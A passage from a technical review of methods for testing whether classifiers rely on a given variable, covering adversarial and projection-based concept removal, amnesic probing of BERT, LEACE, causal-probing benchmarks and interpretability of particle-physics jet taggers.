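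A more powerful adversary would make this problem worse. The desired encoder's output reveals the concept, because 1 and −3 occur only when the concept is positive, and 3 and −1 only when it is negative. The other encoder has used the concept to compensate, so its output reveals nothing about it. A perfect probe would therefore pass the encoder that uses the concept and fail the one that does not.

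An adversary's loss depends on more than its accuracy, so the full training objective could still favour the desired encoder. Kumar and colleagues prove that training will move away from this encoder, even if it starts there, when two further conditions hold. First, the task label and the concept must agree in the examples closest to the main classifier's boundary. Second, the concept's features must predict the task label in those examples more strongly than they predict the concept in the examples closest to the adversary's boundary, after allowing for the size of the adversary's weight.

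### Experiments on text

Real networks need not satisfy these assumptions, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without imposing them. Three of the data sets were real, and they used 10,000 examples from each. One was MultiNLI, where the task was to decide whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first. The concept was whether the second sentence contained a negation word such as "never" or "nothing", since these words are more common in contradictions. The other two data sets came from Elazar and Goldberg's Twitter tasks of predicting mentions, with gender as the concept, and predicting sentiment, with race as the concept.

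The fourth data set was synthetic. The task was to detect number words, and the concept was sentence length, which Kumar and colleagues increased by adding the word "pad" ten times. They could therefore change the length directly and measure how much the classifier's predicted probability changed.

The null-space projection experiments began with classifiers meant to be clean, each trained on examples with a single value of the concept. The MultiNLI classifier, for example, was trained only on sentences without negation words. This training did not encourage it to learn a rule about negation, but those words could still affect its output when they appeared.

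They then ran the projections on data in which the task label and the concept agreed in a chosen share of examples. On MultiNLI, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance at every level of agreement except 50%, where the two are uncorrelated. On the Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the label and concept were correlated. When the final layer was retrained after each projection, accuracy fell less, but still by more than 20% on three of the data sets when agreement was above 80%.

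With 80% agreement on the synthetic text, an experimenter who stopped when accuracy first dropped would have kept a classifier that relied on length more than the original did. At that stage, changing the length of a sentence moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

### The spuriousness score

In real text it is seldom possible to change only the concept, so Kumar and colleagues also propose an indirect measure. A classifier that uses the concept should do badly on examples where the usual correlation is reversed, such as contradictions without negation words and non-contradictions with them. They call these the minority groups. The spuriousness score compares the classifier's accuracy on these groups with that of a clean classifier:

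ψ = | 1 − (classifier's minority accuracy) / (clean classifier's minority accuracy) |

Suppose a clean classifier is right 80% of the time in every group.

| Classifier | Accuracy where the correlation holds | Accuracy where it is reversed | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Uses the concept | 95% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Weak, but ignores the concept | 60% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Overcorrects for the concept | 60% | 90% | 0.125 |

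A score of zero is reassuring, but a high score could mean that the classifier uses the concept in the usual way, overcorrects for it, or is inaccurate. Reporting accuracy on both kinds of group distinguishes these cases.

On the synthetic text, Kumar and colleagues compared the score with how much the predicted probability changed when they altered the length directly. The correlation was 0.83 with 10% of the labels randomly flipped and 0.95 with 30% flipped. The p-values imply that each correlation comes from only about six data points, so the agreement is encouraging but imprecise.

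### A clean classifier that began to use the concept

On MultiNLI, adversarial removal lowered the spuriousness score compared with ordinary training, but no penalty strength that Kumar and colleagues tried brought the score to zero. On the two Twitter tasks, removal made no significant difference.

They then applied the adversarial method to clean classifiers, trained on data where the task label and the concept were uncorrelated. The spuriousness score rose once adversarial training began, both on MultiNLI and on the synthetic text, though a sound removal method should have left these classifiers clean.

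The adversary may not have caused the higher spuriousness scores in both cases. The adversarial stage also used new training data in which the label and the concept were correlated, and ordinary training on such data teaches a classifier to use the concept. On MultiNLI, ordinary training produced higher scores than adversarial training did, so the adversary may only have failed to prevent the increase. The synthetic text provides stronger evidence that the adversary was the cause. With 10% or 30% of the labels flipped, ordinary training on correlated data kept the score at zero, while adversarial training raised it. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the problem.

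Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a frozen representation, and the proofs for adversarial removal also assume linear layers. They studied only two removal methods and conjecture that others based on probes will fail in similar ways. Their adversary did not receive the task label. An adversary that has the label gains less from task features, so the experiments don't show how well removal within each class would work.

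### Removing a stand-in for the real quantity

Sometimes the score does become less dependent on *m*, but *m* was only a stand-in for the quantity of interest. Ghosh and Nachman studied this problem in physics, where that quantity is often the error in a simulation. Nobody knows the error exactly, so physicists estimate it by comparing two simulation programs or varying an arbitrary setting.

In the W-tagging case described earlier, adversarial training halved the difference between Pythia and Herwig but not the difference between Pythia and Sherpa. Physicists often have only two such simulation programs and treat the difference between them as the uncertainty. Without Sherpa, they would have wrongly concluded that the uncertainty had halved. Other training settings brought Pythia and Herwig closer together, but the results varied widely between training runs.

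The other case involved a continuous setting, the factorisation scale. The classifier had to distinguish collisions that produce a single top quark from those that produce a W boson and jets, using 12 measurements of each collision. In calculations of such processes, the factorisation scale is an arbitrary boundary between short-distance and long-distance physics. An exact calculation would not depend on it, so physicists usually estimate the error of an approximate calculation by halving and doubling the scale.

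Ghosh and Nachman trained on the simplest approximation, leading order, to compare it with the next, more accurate one. The ordinary classifier accepted about one background collision in 75 when it kept 10% of the single-top collisions. Its background rejection was about 15% lower when they simulated the single-top collisions with the more accurate approximation.

They then trained an adversary to predict the scale from the classifier's score. This reduced the classifier's sensitivity to the scale, which physicists vary to estimate the error, by a factor of two or more. It also roughly halved the classifier's background rejection. But the error itself, the difference between the two levels of approximation, stayed about the same or grew.

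Adding Sherpa or the more accurate calculation to the training would not solve the problem, because some other variation would always be missing. Ghosh and Nachman therefore advise against decorrelating this kind of uncertainty until physicists know all of its components.

The same problem can arise when *m* is a label for something more complicated. For example, a classifier may produce the same distribution of scores for scans from two hospitals but still depend on the scanner settings that distinguish both from a third.

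### Tests that catch these failures

**Kumar and colleagues recommend running the removal method on a clean classifier** as a basic check. The experimenter can train the clean classifier on examples with only one value of *m*, or on data in which *m* and the label are uncorrelated, and then apply the method with the same settings as in the main test. If the clean classifier loses 10 points of accuracy, a 10-point loss in the classifier under test is no evidence of reliance. If the clean classifier starts to use *m*, the method is unsuitable. When the method involves further training, a second copy of the clean classifier should have the same training without the removal step, to separate the effect of removal from the effect of the new data.

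**One check is to examine the groups where the usual correlation is reversed.** These groups can be small. If *m* agrees with the label in 90% of 2,000 test examples, only 200 examples have the reversed correlation, and an accuracy of 80% on them has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. Collecting extra examples for these groups is often worthwhile. The check can't detect reliance on *m* in the exclusive-or case, where there is no correlation to reverse, and a classifier that compensates well may also pass it. Detecting reliance in either case requires changing *m* directly, or changing the classifier's estimate of it, as in the experiment by Lohaus and colleagues.

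If *m* stands in for something broader, the experimenter should keep at least one other version of it out of the training, such as a third simulation program or a third hospital. Training should reduce the classifier's sensitivity to the held-out version as well as to the versions used in training. If the experimenter uses the held-out version to choose λ, it becomes part of the training, and the final check needs another one.

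## Testing the trained classifier itself

An experimenter can test whether an existing classifier relies on *m* by changing *m*, keeping the classifier's weights fixed, and checking whether the score changes. This also works in the exclusive-or example, where flipping *m* flips every output even though the output is statistically independent of *m*.

The change is easy to make when *m* has its own input column. Some variables, such as jet mass or the opinion of the food in a restaurant review, have no such column. For these, the experimenter can edit the input so that it expresses a different value of *m*, or edit the representation that the earlier layers pass to the later ones.

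### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) edited BERT's representations to find out what grammatical information the model uses to predict words. BERT represents each word as 768 numbers, which its last layer turns into a prediction. The method has four steps.

1. Delete the directions that predict a property, such as the word's part of speech, using the null-space projection described earlier, known as INLP. Stop when a new linear probe does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common value.
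2. Pass the edited numbers to BERT's unchanged last layer and measure how often it predicts the right word.
3. Delete the same number of random directions instead, to see how much damage any deletion of that size would do.
4. Give the model the true value of the property as an extra input, retrain only the last layer, and see whether accuracy recovers.

In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any removal. A dependency label gives a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

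| Property | Directions deleted | Probe, before removal | Words, after random deletion | Words, after removal | Words, after restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
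| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

The coarse part of speech gives the clearest evidence of use. Removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, random deletion lowered it by only 4, and restoring it brought accuracy back. Removing phrase boundaries had no such effect, although probes could predict them well. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them only in earlier layers.

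They conclude that probe accuracy is a poor guide to what a model uses. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only about 0.09. However, with six data points, only a correlation above about 0.8 would have been statistically significant, so the phrase boundaries are stronger evidence than this correlation.

The 87-point drop from removing dependency labels is weaker evidence that BERT relies on them than it appears, because random deletion lowered accuracy by 82 points. Elazar and colleagues also ran the test with the words hidden from BERT, as they are during its training. Removing dependency labels then took 820 directions, more than the representation's 768 dimensions. Accuracy was 4.67% after both the removal and the random deletion, as expected if neither left anything of the representation.

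Restoring the property is a useful but inconclusive check. Adding the true labels without removing anything raised accuracy 3 to 4 points above the original 94%, so full recovery would be about 97% or 98%. Accuracy after restoring the detailed part of speech was about 5 points below that. The removal had probably also destroyed other information, a risk that Kumar and colleagues later proved for projection methods in general.

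### Deleting fewer directions

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with two gentler methods.

Mean projection removes a property without using a probe. For each value of the property, it takes the average representation of examples with that value, subtracts the average of all other examples, and deletes the direction of the difference. It therefore deletes at most 12 directions for a property with 12 values, whereas INLP deleted 240 in the replication.

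LEACE makes the smallest average squared change that leaves every number in the representation with zero covariance with the property. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the formula as:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is the representation, μ its mean and Σ its covariance matrix. Read from the right, the formula first centres the representation and rescales it so that its dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P then selects the directions that covary with the property. The last steps undo the rescaling and subtract the result from x.

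An invented example shows how the methods differ. Suppose *m* and *z* are independent, and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The representation has two numbers, *a* = *m* and *b* = *m* + *z*. The label is *z*, and the classifier outputs *b* − *a*, which equals *z* whatever the value of *m*.

| Method | *a* afterwards | *b* afterwards | Score, *b* − *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *m* | *m* + *z* | *z* |
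| INLP, one round | 0 | *m* + *z* | *m* + *z* |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean projection | −*z*/2 | *z*/2 | *z* |
| LEACE | 0 | *z* | *z* |

INLP first deletes *a*, which predicts *m* perfectly. Because *b* also carries some information about *m*, the next round deletes *b*, which removes *z* as well. The classifier's accuracy falls to chance even though its score never depended on *m*. Mean projection and LEACE both remove *m* without changing the score. LEACE changes the representation less, by an average squared distance of 2, compared with 2.5 for mean projection. If the label of every example is available, *LEACE* (2023) gives a simpler version that subtracts the part of each representation that a linear regression on the label predicts.

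In the replication, these gentler methods greatly changed the results. The table shows word accuracy in per cent, again with the words visible.

| | Dependency label | Part of speech, detailed | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random control for INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Random control for mean projection | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
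| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random control for LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

All three properties still matter, but much less than they appeared to with INLP. Their order also changed. Dependency labels appeared most important in the original study, but removing them lowered accuracy by about 15 points with mean projection and about 7 with LEACE, compared with 29 and 23 for the detailed part of speech. Restoring the labels now brought accuracy back to between 96% and 97% in every case.

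For two of the properties, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the directions INLP found, so Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish a causal link for those properties. The random control may have been too harsh. For dependency labels, it deleted 779 random directions, enough to remove all 768 dimensions, while the directions INLP finds can overlap and leave part of the representation intact. Either way, a test that deletes nearly the whole representation can't show whether the classifier relies on a particular property.

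The new methods also have limits. A few extreme examples can shift the averages that mean projection uses. LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the representation, at least on the data used to fit LEACE. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score may still rank the groups better than chance. Suppose the score is always 1 in one group, while in the other it is 0 two thirds of the time and 3 otherwise. The group averages are equal, but if we compare one random member of each group, the first group's member has the higher score two thirds of the time. A later nonlinear layer could use such differences, so some researchers prefer the nonlinear erasure methods described earlier.

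### Deleting a value or swapping it

An experimenter can also replace a property's value in the representation instead of deleting the property. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on verb agreement. BERT had to choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The target property was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the edit should leave the number of the nearer noun ("keys") unchanged.

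They measured two qualities with probes trained on separate data from the probes used for editing.

**Completeness** is how close the probe's prediction of the target property is to the intended prediction. The probe should give plural a probability of 1 after a perfect swap from singular to plural, and should give singular and plural 0.5 each after a perfect deletion. If it gives either one 0.83 after a deletion, it is off by 0.33, and the completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.33 = 0.34.

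**Selectivity** is how little the probe's prediction of the other property changes. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, it has changed by 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, or one third, so selectivity is about 0.67.

Canby and colleagues define a reliability score as the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. The table shows results in BERT's last layer for four of the six methods, each at its most reliable setting.

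| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Swap, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Swap, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Delete, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Delete, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

For every method, strengthening the edit eventually damaged the other property. No method was reliable in all layers. Nonlinear swaps did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in the last three.

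AlterRep and INLP use the same probes, so the probes can't explain the large gap in completeness between the two methods. INLP deletes the directions that the probes find, while AlterRep moves the representation along them to the other side of the probes' boundaries. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion itself causes the gap. Swapping "boy" for "boys" gives an ordinary English sentence, but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. A representation without number is therefore unlike anything that the measuring probes, or BERT's later layers, have processed.

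The completeness measure may also understate how well deletion works. Suppose deletion works perfectly, but the probe, given unfamiliar representations, assigns singular a probability of 0.83 for every sentence. Its output reveals nothing about the subject, yet completeness is only 0.34. A fresh probe trained on the edited representations would show whether the information is still there. But Canby and colleagues ask what the model's existing layers can read, which a fresh probe would not measure.

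The effect of swapping is also easier to see. If BERT relies entirely on the subject's number, deleting it should reduce accuracy to about 50%, and swapping it to about 0%. Most settings of AlterRep did lower BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero.

*MidSteer* (2026) describes erasure as making the covariance with the property zero, and switching as reversing the covariance's sign. In the example with *a* and *b*, LEACE subtracts *m* from both numbers. Subtracting 2*m* instead gives −*m* and −*m* + *z*, which is the representation of an example with the opposite value of *m*. The score is still *z*, so the swap correctly shows that the classifier does not rely on *m*.

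### Protecting a related concept

As in the pacemaker example, removing one concept can also remove others correlated with it. If diners who like the food also tend to like the service, erasing information about food quality from a review's representation may also erase some information about service quality.

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by continuing a language model's training with extra tasks, chosen using a diagram of which concepts influence which. An adversarial task trains the model to lose information about the concept under test, here the food, while another task trains it to keep information about a control concept, here the service. The resulting counterfactual language model is meant to represent each text as if the model had no information about the food. The estimated effect for a review is the difference between the predictions made with this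 model and with the original.

The control concept is an advantage over plain projection, but it protects only what the experimenter thinks to include. CausaLM also loses some of the benefit of leaving the classifier unchanged, because its extra training produces another model, as shortcut testing does, and may change more than the chosen concept.

### Benchmarks with known effects

To judge these methods, researchers need cases in which they know how much a concept affects the classifier. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, created such cases by paying people to edit restaurant reviews. Each edit changed or removed the opinion of one aspect (food, service, noise or ambiance) and kept everything else the same. This produced a collection of 15,089 texts from 2,299 original reviews. Five people labelled each text for every aspect and its overall star rating.

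Running a classifier on a review before and after an edit gives the true effect of that edit on the classifier's output. If changing the review's description of the food from good to bad lowers the predicted probability of five stars from 0.6 to 0.2, the effect is −0.4. An explanation method that estimates −0.1 has an error of 0.3. Abraham and colleagues compare the true and estimated effects for all the star ratings at once.

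Most of the six methods tested, including INLP and CausaLM, could not beat a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review whose aspects match those of the edited one and uses the classifier's output on that review. It needs no access to the classifier's internals. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) later trained a second model to imitate how the classifier responds to both original and approximately edited texts.

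Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, argue that CEBaB is too simple because its reviews are short and it has only four concepts. They wrote explicit rules for how concepts influence one another, used those rules to draw a value for each concept, and had GPT-4o turn the values into texts of about 300 words. To make a counterfactual, they changed one concept, recalculated everything that depends on it, and generated the text again with the same background details. Their three tasks were to predict violence against nurses, diagnose a disease from a forum post, and screen job applicants.

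They scored each method by its error and by how often it ranked the effects of two changes correctly. They used LEACE only for diagnosis, where erasing a symptom naturally means that the patient does not have it.

| Method, disease task | Error (lower is better) | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Closest real text, by a classifier trained on the task | 0.36 | 75% |
| Closest real text, by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 70% |
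| Text edited by a language model | 0.67 | 36% |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 46% |

LEACE ranked the effects no better than chance, possibly because it moves a representation to a neutral point between "has the symptom" and "does not have it", which isn't the same as removing the symptom from the text. LEACE did better at finding which symptoms matter most overall. For one classifier, its top three included two of the true top three.

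Texts edited by a language model had done better than matching on the CEBaB benchmark. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because people wrote CEBaB's counterfactuals, and language models are good at imitating such edits. A method's ranking can therefore depend on how a benchmark defines a change.

The definition also affects what "true effect" means. CEBaB's editors kept the other aspects fixed, so the effect is close to the classifier's reliance on the edited aspect. In LIBERTy's job applications, gender influences education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can change those too. A classifier that ignores gender but uses education would still respond to the change. That response is a real effect of gender on the decision, but it isn't evidence that the classifier uses gender directly.

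### What jet taggers use

*The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2026) applies similar methods to a network that separates jets started by quarks from those started by gluons. The network summarises each jet in 64 numbers. A new classifier using only three combinations of these numbers reached an AUC above 0.89, compared with 0.902 for the full network. The combinations mainly tracked the number and variety of particles in the jet, how widely its energy spreads, and how evenly the particles share its momentum.

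These correlations suggest what the tagger uses but don't establish it. A classifier trained on seven hand-built quantities of this kind had an AUC of 0.884, so the quantities did not capture everything in the tagger.

Rai and Ganguly switched off attention heads in their top-quark tagger by setting the heads' outputs to zero, which shows how much the tagger's score depends on them. The tagger has 16 of these heads, which determine how much information each particle's representation takes from the others. With only the six most important heads switched on, the tagger had an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full network. Eight of 200 random sets of six heads did at least as well as those six.

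Several of these heads concentrate on pairs of particles with a large combined mass, which are typical of a W boson's decay, part of a top quark's decay. The tagger represents more than mass, because a linear fit could also recover a measure of two-pronged shape well from the layers, even after Rai and Ganguly subtracted the part of it that jet mass predicts.

Rai and Ganguly also set individual inputs to zero. For each pair of particles, the tagger receives the logarithms of the squared mass m², the angle Δ, the momentum share z of the softer particle, and k_T, the softer particle's momentum multiplied by the angle. Removing k_T changed the average score most. This does not show that k_T matters more than mass, because the inputs are redundant. For small angles,

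m² ≈ k_T² (1 − z) / z

so the tagger can work out the pair's mass after the experimenter zeroes that input. Zero is also not a neutral value for a logarithm, since it corresponds to a mass of one unit. Some of the change may therefore be a reaction to unfamiliar inputs. This is a real risk with this tagger, which became strongly confident that jets were background when Rai and Ganguly added random noise to them.

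A more direct test of reliance on jet mass would erase or swap the mass in the tagger's layers and measure how much the score changes. Erasing only the linear trend with mass would be too weak, because a tagger may respond to how close the mass is to the top quark's. The experimenter could instead apply LEACE to mass bins, so that the average representation is the same in every bin. This would also remove shape information that varies with mass, so the test would still need the random and restoration controls.

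### Shapley values with correlated inputs

Attribution methods score the importance of each input without permanently removing it. *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (Patel and Ganguly, 2026) applied three of these methods to several taggers and found that their scores for parts of a jet correlate with established measures of jet shape. This agreement is reassuring, but the scores can be misleading when inputs are correlated.

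Vent and colleagues calculated Shapley values for a small classifier with four inputs, including the number of particles and the jet's width. Quark jets tend to be narrow and have few particles. Yet in the Shapley values, narrowness counted as evidence for a *gluon* jet.

A hypothetical linear score shows how this can happen. Let n be the number of particles and w the width, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Suppose the quark score is −2n + w. A jet with w = −1 has n = −0.8 on average, so its average score is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, which favours a quark. But the usual calculation varies each input as if it were independent of the others, so it assigns the width a contribution of −1, which favours a gluon.

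Vent and colleagues describe this as a limitation of the method, but the value of −1 is true to the model and misleads only someone who reads it as true to the data. The calculation also evaluates the classifier at combinations of width and particle number that hardly ever occur. This is a problem if the classifier is nonlinear, because the training data contain little information about how it should behave there.

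To fix this, they replaced the width with a related quantity that is nearly uncorrelated with the number of particles. The Shapley values then matched physical expectations better, and the AUC rose from 0.863 to 0.872. But changing the inputs meant training a new classifier, so the clearer explanation does not apply to the old one. To test an existing classifier, the experimenter can vary correlated inputs together, or compare real examples that differ mainly in the variable under test.

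### Matching the question to the test

The table matches the three meanings of "uses" from the start to the tests that address them.

| Question | Test | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the variable carry information about the label? | Train near-optimal classifiers with and without *m*, to measure what it adds to the other inputs. Plane *m* and retrain, to measure the separation that disappears along with it. | A weak network misses information, and planing misses variables that are useful only in combination. |
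| Could a classifier do as well without the variable? | Retrain with *m* removed, check the removal with fresh probes within each class, and compare performance with the baseline. | The removal fails, or it destroys other information. |
| Does this classifier rely on the variable? | Keep the weights fixed. Scramble or swap *m* in the inputs, use edited examples, or erase or swap *m* in the representation, and measure the change in score. Compare with random edits of the same size. | The edit also changes correlated features, or creates examples unlike any the classifier has processed. |
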